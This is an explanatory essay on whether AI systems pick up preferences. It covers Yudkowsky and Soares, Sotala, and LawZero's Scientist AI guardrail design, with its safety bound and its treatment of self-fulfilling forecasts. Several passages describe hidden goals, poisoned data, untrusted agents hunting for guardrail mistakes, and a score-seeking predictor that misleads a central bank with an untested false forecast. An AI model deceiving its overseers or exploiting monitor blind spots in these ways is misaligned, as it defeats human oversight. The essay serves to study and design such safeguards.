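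Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to anger. People can predict what Alice will do when she is angry by letting part of themselves become angry and noticing what they would do. This works because their brains are similar to hers. A network starts training with nothing like a human brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for it to learn about anger by becoming angry. They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually keeps track of many possibilities, while a simulation plays out one. The network that gives Anna's left and right cans equal probability is keeping track of both possibilities.

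They do expect AI systems to want things in another sense. Their *Resources for Chapter 3* says that a system wants an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not it feels anything. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they say such wants arise because behaving as if one wants something helps one to succeed.

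On this account, an AI's wants come mainly from training that rewards success. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* describes a dirty joke most likely to end in a swear word. ChatGPT may be able to predict that ending, but it will often steer towards a different punchline because its developers trained it not to swear. Harder tasks require more persistence. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a system could cure ageing without doggedly working around obstacles, and they expect companies to train systems to work that way.

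The resulting wants need not match what the training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but people evolved a separate desire for hot meals rather than wanting food only as a means to having children. Such desires still led people to have many descendants until they became clever enough to invent birth control. *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* similarly argues that an AI system pursuing a training target has to act as though it wants something, but needn't want the target itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be "weird and alien pursuits", which need not resemble any drive that people write about.

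They think even pure prediction training would probably lead to steering eventually. A good predictor has to direct its own attention, and the best way to predict something is sometimes to change the world, as scientists do when they run an experiment. The first point seems right, but directing attention doesn't require a preference about what happens outside the network. The second doesn't apply to a network that learns from fixed text because, as Janus pointed out, people have already written the words it has to predict.

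The disagreement about where an AI system's wants come from affects what developers should do. If the wants come from the text the system imitates, training it on better text should improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that, as far as they knew in late 2024, nobody had trained a model only on kind things people have said. They think such a model might move them to tears but would still be performing.

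### Caring about the people one simulates

Kaj Sotala is more hopeful. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), he suggests that human kindness consists of simulating what someone else wants, plus an extra component that makes us value their getting it. His example is a friend who collects dolls. The dolls don't interest him, but thinking of her getting a new one makes him happy because he can imagine how much she will enjoy it.

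Caring about someone's preferences is different from sharing them. If a shop has one can of Anna's favourite soup left, a system that shares her taste wants the can for itself, but one that cares about her preferences wants her to have it.

Sotala argues that people have to simulate one another even to cooperate in simple ways. Two people who carry a table across a room usually know, without discussing it, who should take which end. An AI system needs a similar ability to follow instructions well, so he thinks it will already have most of the machinery for kindness. We can write his idea as

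G(x) = w U(x)

where U(x) is the system's estimate of how much Anna wants x, w is how much it cares about her, and G(x) is how much it values x as a result. Nearly all the complexity is in U. But a system that only forecasts her shopping has a w of zero, and one that wants to frustrate her has a negative w, and both of them need an equally good U. Sotala gives an example of this himself: a servant who hates his master still has to anticipate what the master wants. So a better simulation makes kindness easier to build, but it doesn't settle whether the system will be kind.

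Even if a system had a positive w, hard questions about U would remain. People sometimes override what a child wants because they think the child will be grateful later, and Sotala acknowledges that such judgements vary between cultures. He also warns that an AI system might come to care about one person or a small group and ignore everyone else's preferences.

In people, w is positive at least some of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares guess at the reason in *Human Values Are Contingent*. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Their brains didn't fully separate modelling someone else's pain from feeling their own, so we wince when a stranger drops a rock on their toe. A network has no pain signals to start from, so it can't predict people this way. An older essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's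 blog posts, also describes empathy as only one possible way of predicting other minds.

Sotala anticipates the objection and replies that language models simulate people fairly well despite working very differently, and that some autistic people learn to understand others through explicit models instead of intuition. These examples show that prediction does not require a shared structure. But if kindness began as a side effect of that shared structure, a system that predicts people another way may never acquire it.

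Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* describes how the side effect could also arise in a machine. Suppose a system learns to estimate how rewarding its own situations are, and its network represents "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" in nearly the same way. Its estimate for the first is then likely to carry over to the second, so that it treats her injury as bad. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) provides some support for the idea that networks can represent self and other in similar ways. In a game designed to encourage cooperation, simple networks formed such shared representations if they had a suitable capacity and the set-up coupled self and other. A base language model doesn't learn to estimate how rewarding its own situations are, because prediction training never marks any situation as good or bad for the network itself.

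### How far the comparison with an actor goes

Both sides compare language models to performers. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an actress to show that someone can play a part without becoming the character. Sotala observes that people play social roles too, such as the ordinary shopper, and can enjoy playing them well for its own sake. He says that performing a role and caring about other people use much of the same machinery.

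The example of the drunks works because drunkenness interferes with prediction, but many preferences don't interfere with it. An actress who came to like tomato soup while learning to play Anna could predict every other customer just as well as before, so someone who adjusted her brain only to improve her predictions would have no reason to remove the new preference. They would also have no reason to give it to her, unless liking soup was the easiest way to learn the part. The comparison therefore shows that a predictor need not take on the states it predicts, but not that it never will.

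An actress also had wants of her own before she took the part, and she keeps them afterwards. Prediction training forms the whole network, so we can't assume that there is a separate person behind its roles. Yudkowsky and Soares say that something unknown and not very human-like is behind them. Defenders of the simulator view would say that nothing behind them need have wants. The comparison with an actress doesn't help to decide between these views, because it assumes a performer with her own mind.

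The objection that a system can imitate a state without having it is stronger for feelings than for preferences. An actress playing an angry character may draw on real anger, since we know she has been angry at some point. We don't know whether a network has ever been angry, so its angry words are weaker evidence that it feels anything.

Post-training weakens the comparison further, because it repeatedly adjusts a network to play one part, the Assistant. The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that this matters, since the post-trained model's forecasts favoured the Assistant's preferred tasks and the base model's typically did not. One of the disliked tasks was helping to poison a city's water, which almost everyone who wrote the base model's training text would have refused to do. In this case, learning to imitate people did not give the network a preference that nearly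 all of them share. However, all the prompts were about which task the model would get, and none had a coin decide whether it would be switched off.

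## The proposal to train a predictor that has no preferences

If a network picks up human drives by learning to continue what people write, one remedy is to build a system that predicts people without continuing their text. The most developed plan for such a system is the Scientist AI, designed by LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In this section, "preference" means a disposition to favour some outcomes in the world over others.

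### Breaking a symmetry

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The laws of physics are not, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way regardless of who is under the tree.

The phrase "all else being equal" matters because a good predictor also treats two outcomes differently when the evidence does. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. One learns by minimising the ordinary log loss, and the other counts one of the classes double. Suppose the task is to predict which can Anna takes, and she takes the left one 60% of the time. The ordinary classifier reports 60%. If "left" counts double, the average penalty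 becomes

−2(0.6) ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75.

| Share of left cans in the data | Ordinary classifier | "Left" counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% |

If we swap the labels "left" and "right" throughout the data, the ordinary classifier's predictions swap too. The other classifier gives "left" a higher probability than "right" in every row, even when Anna usually goes right, so its bias can't come from her.

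Fornasiere and colleagues say that the second classifier has a preference, but it is a preference about answers, and the classifier does nothing to get more left-hand cans sold. Developers sometimes add such weights on purpose, for instance because missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, and then the weight reflects what the developers value.

Under the definition, Anna can also pick one of two identical cans without being goal-directed about which one she gets, because she has no preference between them.

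Agency has three ingredients in this account: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale, for example, can only display a weight. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one ingredient greatly reduces the danger, and they want a highly intelligent system with few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. By their definition, a base model is not goal-directed as a predictor of its training text, though sampling from it often produces goal-directed behaviour.

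### Separating what is true from what people said

LawZero therefore wants to change the training data. Software would sort every record into one of two kinds and give each kind a different syntax. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems would become factual statements. Everything else would become a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Bengio (2025) called this process "truthification" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, and LawZero now calls it contextualisation.

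Suppose a shop camera shows Anna taking the left can on 3 May. The dataset can record as a fact that she took it. If she texts a friend that day, "I'd rather starve than eat mushrooms", the dataset records that she wrote those words to the friend, which is true even if she was exaggerating.

During training, the system has to explain why Anna wrote her texts. Whenever a record contains a claim, the system must consider that the person may have made it because it is true, or for another reason, such as to make a joke. A base model that learns from Anna's texts gets better at writing texts like hers, while LawZero's predictor should get better at estimating whether she dislikes mushrooms. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would begin to repeat them, whereas this predictor would mainly learn more about the people making them.

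A user can then ask two different questions about the same statement. Asking in factual syntax whether Anna dislikes mushrooms should return the predictor's own estimate of whether she does, but if the user asks whether Anna would say that she dislikes them, the predictor forecasts what she would say.

### A predictor and a generator of explanations

The predictor takes a statement y and some background x, and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the answer might be 0.05. Training pushes these answers towards a Bayesian posterior:

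P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

The prior, P_0, assigns probabilities before the system has seen any data. D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and the posterior is the prior updated on that dataset.

Suppose there are only two theories about Anna. On the first, she takes each can half the time. On the second, her left hand is usually free, so she takes the left can 80% of the time. The prior considers them equally likely, and the camera has recorded three visits, on all of which she went left. The first theory gave that a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125 and the second 0.8³ = 0.512. The second theory now has a probability of 0.512/(0.125 + 0.512), or about 0.80, and the forecast for her next visit is

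0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.74

Fornasiere and colleagues stress that the Scientist AI would have no drive to run experiments that a curious scientist might try, such as handing Anna a bag to carry in her left hand to see what happens. When two theories fit the data equally well, it would average their predictions without trying to settle which is correct.

No computer can average over every theory of the world, so LawZero adds a second network, called the generator in the earlier overview and the Explainer in the later paper. This network proposes statements that might be relevant, such as "Anna carries her bag in her right hand". The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets of statements. People can also inspect the proposed statements as a written explanation.

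LawZero does not require the generator to be neutral. The arrangement resembles a computer science setup in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a limited but reliable verifier. If the predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, the average would be the same whatever the generator proposed. Real networks fall short of this, so a generator that kept leaving out the hazards could still distort the answer.

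### Training that ignores consequences

A careless training process could still reward the predictor for what its answers cause. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

The remedy is consequence invariance, which means that a prediction's effects on the world never influence which predictor the training process selects. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes and scoring a version of the network on the effects its answers are expected to have. It also rules out choosing between saved versions by how well they did after release, so a developer who kept only the versions that customers liked would bring the problem back.

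The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Events after its release may also enter the dataset for a later training run as ordinary records. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, separate code selects one using rules that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Imagine shuffling the possible futures while leaving the past alone, and only in ways that preserve every probability in the prior. Let σ stand for one such shuffle. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

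Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every σ, so that the shuffle never changes an answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior P_n has this property. A posterior is a ratio of two prior probabilities, both of which include the data. The data lie in the past, so σ doesn't affect them, and it doesn't change either prior probability, so the ratio stays the same.

In one of their examples, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and the announcement becomes the true chance as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. To drive the counter to +10, a predictor would announce 75% whenever the counter was below 10. But each future in this set-up has a mirror image that is equally likely in the prior, so an invariant predictor that announces 75% at +5 must announce 25% at −5, which pushes the counter away from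 +10. So no invariant predictor can steer the counter towards +10 from every position on the line.

An invariant predictor could still steer it towards zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because a pull towards zero stays the same when positive and negative values are swapped. Invariance excludes only preferences that break a symmetry in the prior. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that answers 50% to every question is invariant too.

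A half-trained network makes lopsided errors and will almost never be invariant. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike at every update. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is hard to certify from a system's behaviour. They also have not fully worked out how the mathematical condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

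### What happens to a question about Anna's can

Suppose a user asks for the probability that Anna will take the left can tomorrow. If the cans are identical and the predictor has no information about her habits, it should answer 0.5. Given the camera records and the two theories above, it should answer 0.74.

Before the user sees this number, the surrounding code, which LawZero calls the scaffold, uses the predictor as a guardrail. It obtains the probability of a harm H, specified by the designers, if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer rather than withholding it would raise the log-odds of H, ln[p/(1 − p)], by a set threshold or more, the user gets the word "noprediction" instead.

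The system should release a forecast about soup. LawZero gives a contrasting example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, releasing the figure raises the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, and the system withholds the answer.

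Fornasiere and colleagues suggest barring the public from asking the predictor about the behaviour of agents, because someone who wants to make a drug could ask what an expert chemist would do. Applied strictly, the rule would also cover questions about Anna, the shopper, and her soup, so a public version might refuse to answer them.

To act as Anna, a system has to take one of the two cans as well as report a probability of 0.5 for each. Unlike an ordinary language model, the predictor has no sampler to make that choice, and it outputs only the estimate.

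Someone could still turn the predictor into an imitator. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could, in principle, recover a language model's predictive distribution by querying the predictor for the probability of each possible next word in a text. A program that did this repeatedly, sampling a word each time, would write Anna's scenes much as a base model does. So even if LawZero builds a predictor without preferences, a simulation of Anna that runs on it may still behave as though it had her preferences.

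The guarded system is not neutral either, because it withholds answers to make H less likely. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail is sensitive to consequences by design. In the dispositional sense, the system as a whole prefers that H not happen, but its designers wrote this preference down where others can check it. When a listener at his 2025 talk asked where the guardrail's values would come from, Bengio said society should choose them, preferably in a democracy.

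The comparison also assumes that withholding a prediction is the safe option. If Anna asks whether soup from a bulging can is safe to eat, "noprediction" could be the harmful answer. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

### The safety bound

The exact posterior is only a target, and training might pass through a dangerous predictor on the way to it. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how likely this is:

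Pr(the predictor at training step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with a system that never answers.

To define the other two terms, we sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the networks have random settings, before any training. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band.

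For example, suppose that in each band at most one network in a million is dangerous at the start, and that training never multiplies this share by more than 50. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

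The theorem doesn't give a value for either term. If training made every predictor in the worst band dangerous, C_bad would have to be at least 1/R_shell, so the bound would be at least 1 and wouldn't restrict the probability. The bound's usefulness depends on whether both terms are small.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a player needs about 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposes measuring agency by the number of bits needed to specify a success this unlikely, about 664 in this example.

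The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because it does assume independence. Networks learn general rules, and a single mistaken rule, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of the predictors in the band had learned that rule, 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues do allow for something like this in a technical appendix, where they note that the estimate can collapse if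 harmful errors lie along directions in which the networks in a band vary most freely.

The case for a small C_bad relies on consequence invariance. Because training never rewards harm, it can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if danger happens to correlate with something training does respond to, such as a good fit to the data. This is a sensible reason to expect less enrichment than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish how much less. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether, among predictors with similar loss, the dangerous ones can be identified from the quantities that drive training, such as gradients.

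Nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Networks with random settings almost never predict well, so sampling them can't show what share of good predictors would be dangerous.

The parts of the argument therefore have different standing:

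| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if C_bad limits the effect of training | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar loss | Argued |
| Training does little to make them more common | Argued |
| Factual questions keep their intended meaning | Argued |
| The predictor approaches the posterior with enough computation | Assumed |
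| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Nobody has rigged the prior or the data | Assumed |

The theorem needs the assumption about the posterior's safety because many answers that are harmless individually could be harmful in combination. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it doesn't cover harm that the posterior fails to predict. If the dataset contains no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, even the exact posterior may rate it as safe, and a predictor that agrees is not dangerous in the theorem's sense.

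LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says that the chance that training will make such a system dangerous is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". This is fair only if readers understand that the conditions include both terms being small.

### Hidden goals

Some researchers fear that a network could develop an inner optimiser, a process that pursues a goal nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would still have to produce coordinated errors, so the bound covers it as it does every other source of danger. The predictor also keeps no memory from one query to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. If the system has to state its reasoning, a false verdict of "safe" requires a chain of statements whose probabilities are inconsistent, and training penalises that inconsistency.

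They concede that beliefs the network can't put into words might stay hidden. Bengio thinks a guardrail can work despite this. He argues that, with enough data and computation, the predictor may fail to reveal something it could have worked out, but it will not confidently assert a falsehood. A guardrail can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and a guardrail has to work with whatever network its developers can afford to train.

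### The prior and the data as a hidden preference

The choice of prior affects the answers. If the prior in the soup example gives the even-handed theory a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the same three camera records lead to a forecast of 59% instead of 74%. Both priors are only judgements of how plausible the two theories are, not preferences about soup. But a shop owner who would profit from the higher forecast could choose the 50% prior for that reason. The proof that the posterior is invariant doesn't rule this out, because it takes the prior as given.

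Bengio and colleagues answer that the prior should be broad and should favour theories with short descriptions, whatever their practical effects. They believe that selecting data to give the posterior a particular effect on the world would be difficult, and that this would be very unlikely to happen by accident. Their analysis does not cover deliberate rigging.

Another listener in 2025 asked about poisoned data, meaning text planted to corrupt a model. Bengio replied that doubtful text would enter the dataset only as something that a source said. This helps against planted falsehoods but not, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, against an attacker who tampers with the software that does the sorting.

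### The unfinished rewriting of the data

LawZero has so far listed requirements for contextualisation but has no finished algorithm. The sorting software would have to decide which records in something like the whole internet are direct measurements. When in doubt, it treats a record as a communication act, which limits the damage from errors but leaves few factual statements outside mathematics and science. The predictor might then never learn what factual syntax means for ordinary matters. It could come to treat "Anna dislikes mushrooms" as meaning that Anna would say she dislikes them, in which case it would again be imitating people.

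Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor gets practice every time it has to judge whether a claim is true. They also expect facts to be the simplest explanation of what people say. For example, Anna's dislike of mushrooms would explain her text to a friend, her restaurant orders and her husband's complaints, which would otherwise need three separate explanations. They treat these expectations as premises to be tested. Asked at the 2025 talk which part of the programme was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio said that the meaning of such unobserved statements might drift. He suggested checking the predictor's interpretations of them against those of an ordinary language model.

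### Agents built on top of the predictor

A short program can turn a predictor without preferences into part of an agent that has them. Suppose a shop's program uses the predictor to estimate how likely Anna is to buy soup if the shop sends her a coupon, a recipe or nothing. The estimates are 40%, 55% and 30%, so the program sends the recipe. If she stops reading recipes, the estimates change and the program switches to coupons. The program steers Anna towards buying soup, although the predictor would give the same estimates if the shop wanted her not to buy it.

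Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built on the predictor may be an agent. They want any goals to be written in code that people can read and audit, because nobody can yet read goals reliably from a network's weights. The code around the predictor can also search databases and run tools, which answers the worry that a system without agency could not compete. The theorem does not cover agents built on the predictor, human misuse or interactions between several predictors.

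LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail for agents that nobody fully trusts. Such an agent has a reason to look for cases that the predictor misjudges, and Bengio says that designers will have to prevent it from exploiting them. The bound doesn't help here because it only limits how often training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor that isn't dangerous can still make mistakes, and an agent that searches through millions of possible actions may need only one mistake to get past the guardrail.

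### Evidence so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves testing its assumptions to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. LawZero does not intend to start the predictor from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualised data could provide early evidence about safety and accuracy.

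In a coin-toss experiment, Marks and colleagues found that a post-trained model favoured the Assistant's preferred tasks. The same experiment would suit testing a predictor of the kind LawZero describes. Such a predictor should give heads a 50% probability whichever task depends on it, and also when heads means that its developers will switch it off.

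## When several predictions are equally accurate

A fair coin lands heads half the time whatever a predictor reports, so only one forecast is accurate. But a forecast can influence other events. If a respected forecaster announces that a bank's customers will probably rush to withdraw their money, customers who read this may do so. The earlier result that log loss has a single best answer assumes that forecasts have no such effects.

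Suppose that the true chance of a run on the bank is 10% if the announced chance is below 50%, and 90% otherwise. A forecast of 30% is wrong, because announcing it makes the true chance 10%. But a forecast of 10% is accurate once announced, and so is a forecast of 90%. Their expected log losses are also equal:

−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.325

The predictor therefore can't use accuracy to select between them. It is in the same position as Anna in front of two identical cans, except that its selection determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

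Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that other disciplines had already described this effect, sociologists as the self-fulfilling prophecy and economists as reflexivity. In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story about it by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, the characters argue over whether a machine built only to predict would end up steering people. In this section, "preference" means a disposition to favour some outcomes in the world over others.

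### How scoring can favour a bank run

Now suppose that a forecast of 50% or more raises the true chance of a run to 99% instead of 90%. The accurate forecasts are then 10%, with an expected loss of 0.325, and 99%, with an expected loss of 0.056. A predictor that aims for the lowest loss on what happens will forecast 99%. It therefore has a preference about the world because of how it is scored, even though its developers asked only for accuracy.

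The predictor favours whichever future is more predictable, regardless of what happens to the bank. If a low forecast reduced the chance of a run to 0.1%, calm would be easier to predict than a run, and the same predictor would forecast calm. It can do this because its forecast comes before the outcome. Janus argued that prediction training gives a language model no reason to do the same, because people have already written the text it has to predict.

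Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied the problem in general. A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting your true belief gives you the best expected score, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. Log loss is an example. In their version of the bank run, an announced chance of q leads to a true chance of

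q − 1.5 (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

This equals q when q is 10%, 60% or 90%, so there are three accurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecast lying between other accurate ones never gets the best score. Here 60% has an expected loss of 0.673, about twice that of 10% or 90%, so a predictor that chooses forecasts to minimise expected loss would never announce it.

The forecast with the best score may not be accurate. Suppose an app shows Anna the chance that she will take the left can. On half of her visits she ignores the app and goes left 60% of the time. On the other half she lets the app choose for her, and it picks left with the probability it has just announced. If the app announces q, the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5q, so the only accurate forecast is 60%, which has an expected loss of 0.673. Announcing 82% makes the true chance 71% and reduces the expected loss to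 0.638. A predictor that minimizes expected loss will therefore announce a chance 11 points too high, because Anna is easier to predict when her choices are more one-sided.

Such errors are common in simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues. Across 948 randomly generated ways for a forecast to influence five possible outcomes, the average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10. For events with two outcomes, they show that a specially designed scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule makes accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours one accurate forecast over another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error.

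### Why the method of training matters

Whether a predictor acquires this preference depends on how it learns from its scores. One method is trial and error, in which developers try many announcements and reinforce those that led to low loss. In the 10% or 99% case, this method reinforces announcing 99%, because that leads to the lowest loss.

Another method takes each outcome as given and corrects the forecast to match it more closely. If the predictor starts by announcing 30%, runs happen 10% of the time, so the corrections move the forecast towards 10%, where it stays. Announcing 99% would have given a lower loss, but the predictor never gets there because the corrections don't account for the forecast's effect on the rate of runs. If it had started at 70%, it would have moved to 99% instead. In the version with three accurate forecasts, starting at 59% leads to 10% and starting at 61%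 leads to 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues think predictors trained in the second way could be safer, because they report what they believe and don't optimise for one accurate forecast over another. Which forecast they give depends on the starting point, which may be arbitrary. This resembles picking, except that the same starting point may lead to the same forecast every time.

Perdomo and colleagues analyse a similar process, in which developers release a model, collect new data on how people responded and retrain it. They identify when this produces a model that accurately predicts the outcomes its own predictions bring about. They call this performative stability. For a forecast of a single event, it means that the forecast is accurate once announced.

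A preference can also enter when developers compare finished systems. Suppose a company installs a forecaster in each of 100 towns, and half the forecasters settle at 10% and half at 99%. If the company keeps those with the lowest average loss, it keeps the ones that caused bank runs, even though training did not reward any forecaster for causing them. Oesterheld and colleagues give a similar warning about automated searches for the best learning method.

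### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One remedy, proposed by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke in 2017, is to ask the predictor what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Software occasionally hides the answer, at random, from everyone until the event is over, and only these hidden answers receive a score. Since nobody reads them beforehand, the predictor can't improve its score by changing what readers do.

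Suppose the chance of a run is 20% when there is no forecast. The predictor's single best answer is then 20%. Its score never depends on the effects of its answer, so it is left with no preference between runs and calm.

However, people usually want to know what will happen once they have read the answer. If a newspaper prints the 20%, the true chance falls to 10%. If the chance without a forecast had been 60%, printing that figure would have raised it to 90%. The method works best for questions whose answers will have little effect, or for readers who can work out the effect of publication themselves. It also does not isolate the predictor if the public can read forecasts from a similar system, because customers will react to those.

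### Asking for the outcome under each possible answer

LawZero's plan for the Scientist AI, its predictor without preferences, uses a different question. Fornasiere and colleagues would ask the predictor how likely the event would be if the predictor output q, even if it would in fact give another answer, and repeat this for different values of q. In the 10% or 90% case, the predictor should reply 10% for every q below 50% and 90% for every other q. Each question has one correct answer, so the predictor doesn't have to choose between equally accurate ones. A separate program can then search for values of q that equal the predictor's reply.

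Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a match as

q = Q(y | x, do(q))

where Q is the predictor's probability for the event y given the background x, and do(q) means that the system releases q as its answer. The notation comes from the study of causes and marks the release as an action. Learning that a forecaster has announced 90% might suggest that the bank was already in trouble, but deciding to announce 90% tells us nothing about the bank's past. The predictor must therefore let do(q) change its estimates of later events only.

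Sometimes no value of q matches. Suppose that a forecast of 50% or more alarms the government into rescuing the bank, which reduces the chance of a run to 10%, while a lower forecast leaves the chance at 90%. Every forecast is then wrong, and even the closest, 50%, is off by 40 points. Bengio and colleagues allow the program to release the answer with the smallest error in such cases, though an error this large seems a good reason to release nothing.

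A harder problem, which Fornasiere and colleagues call open, is whether the predictor's replies are right. We can only test the value of q that the system releases. Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial cases in which forecasts change the outcome and adding the results to the training data. This would give the predictor some relevant examples, but a rumour in a toy market may not spread as it would among a real bank's customers.

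A predictor that does care about its score can also use untested answers to mislead. For example, a central bank might be deciding whether to guarantee deposits when the true chance of a run is 30% with the guarantee and 99% without it. If the bank gives the guarantee, an honest predictor's expected loss is 0.611. If the predictor instead claims that a run is 99.9% likely even with the guarantee, the bank may decide not to give it. The false claim is then never tested, and the predictor's expected loss is only 0.056 because it gave the true figure of 99% for the option the bank chose.

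*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes two ways to prevent this. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can get accurate answers by sometimes taking each available action at random, but few central banks would risk a bank run to check a forecast. The paper's own solution is to have several predictors compete, so that one gains only what another loses. If two predictors are both honest, their scores cancel out whichever action follows, so neither benefits from a more predictable world. If one lies and the central bank acts on the other's honest forecast of 30%, the liar's expected loss is about 4.8, compared with 0.6 for the honest predictor.

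Asking about each possible answer gives the surrounding program two equally accurate predictions, 10% and 90%. The program needs a rule for choosing between them.

### Rules for selecting an accurate answer

The table shows which forecast several rules select in the three versions of the bank run.

| Rule | 10% or 90% accurate | 10% or 99% accurate | 10%, 60% or 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Tie | 99% | Tie between 10% and 90% |
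| Least commitment about the future | Tie | 10% | 60% |
| Lowest chance of a run | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random draw | Either | Either | Any of the three |

Bengio and colleagues want audited criteria for this step, such as selecting the accurate forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the code publishes the 10% forecast. As with the guardrail, the remaining preference is the designers' own. The predictor would give the same replies if the designers had preferred a run.

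The same code also compares each forecast with giving no forecast. If the chance of a run is 20% without a forecast, announcing 90% raises the log-odds of a run by about 3.6, so the guardrail would withhold that forecast unless its threshold were very lenient. Announcing 10% lowers the log-odds, so the code can release that forecast.

Choosing the least harmful forecast is attractive when forecasting bank runs because almost everyone wants to avoid one. It is harder to apply to an election between two candidates if predicting a win for either would make that candidate win. Whoever wrote the criteria for selecting forecasts would then be choosing the winner, and this would not become acceptable just because an audit revealed it.

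Fornasiere and colleagues mention the rule of picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future", regardless of whether the outcome is good or bad. This can be measured by entropy, which for an accurate forecast equals its expected log loss. The rule then selects the accurate forecast with the highest expected loss, which reverses the preference that scoring creates. In the 10% or 99% case, a forecaster following the rule announces 10%. With three accurate forecasts, the forecaster announces 60% because it leaves the outcome most uncertain, even though 10% would be just as accurate and much better for the bank's customers.

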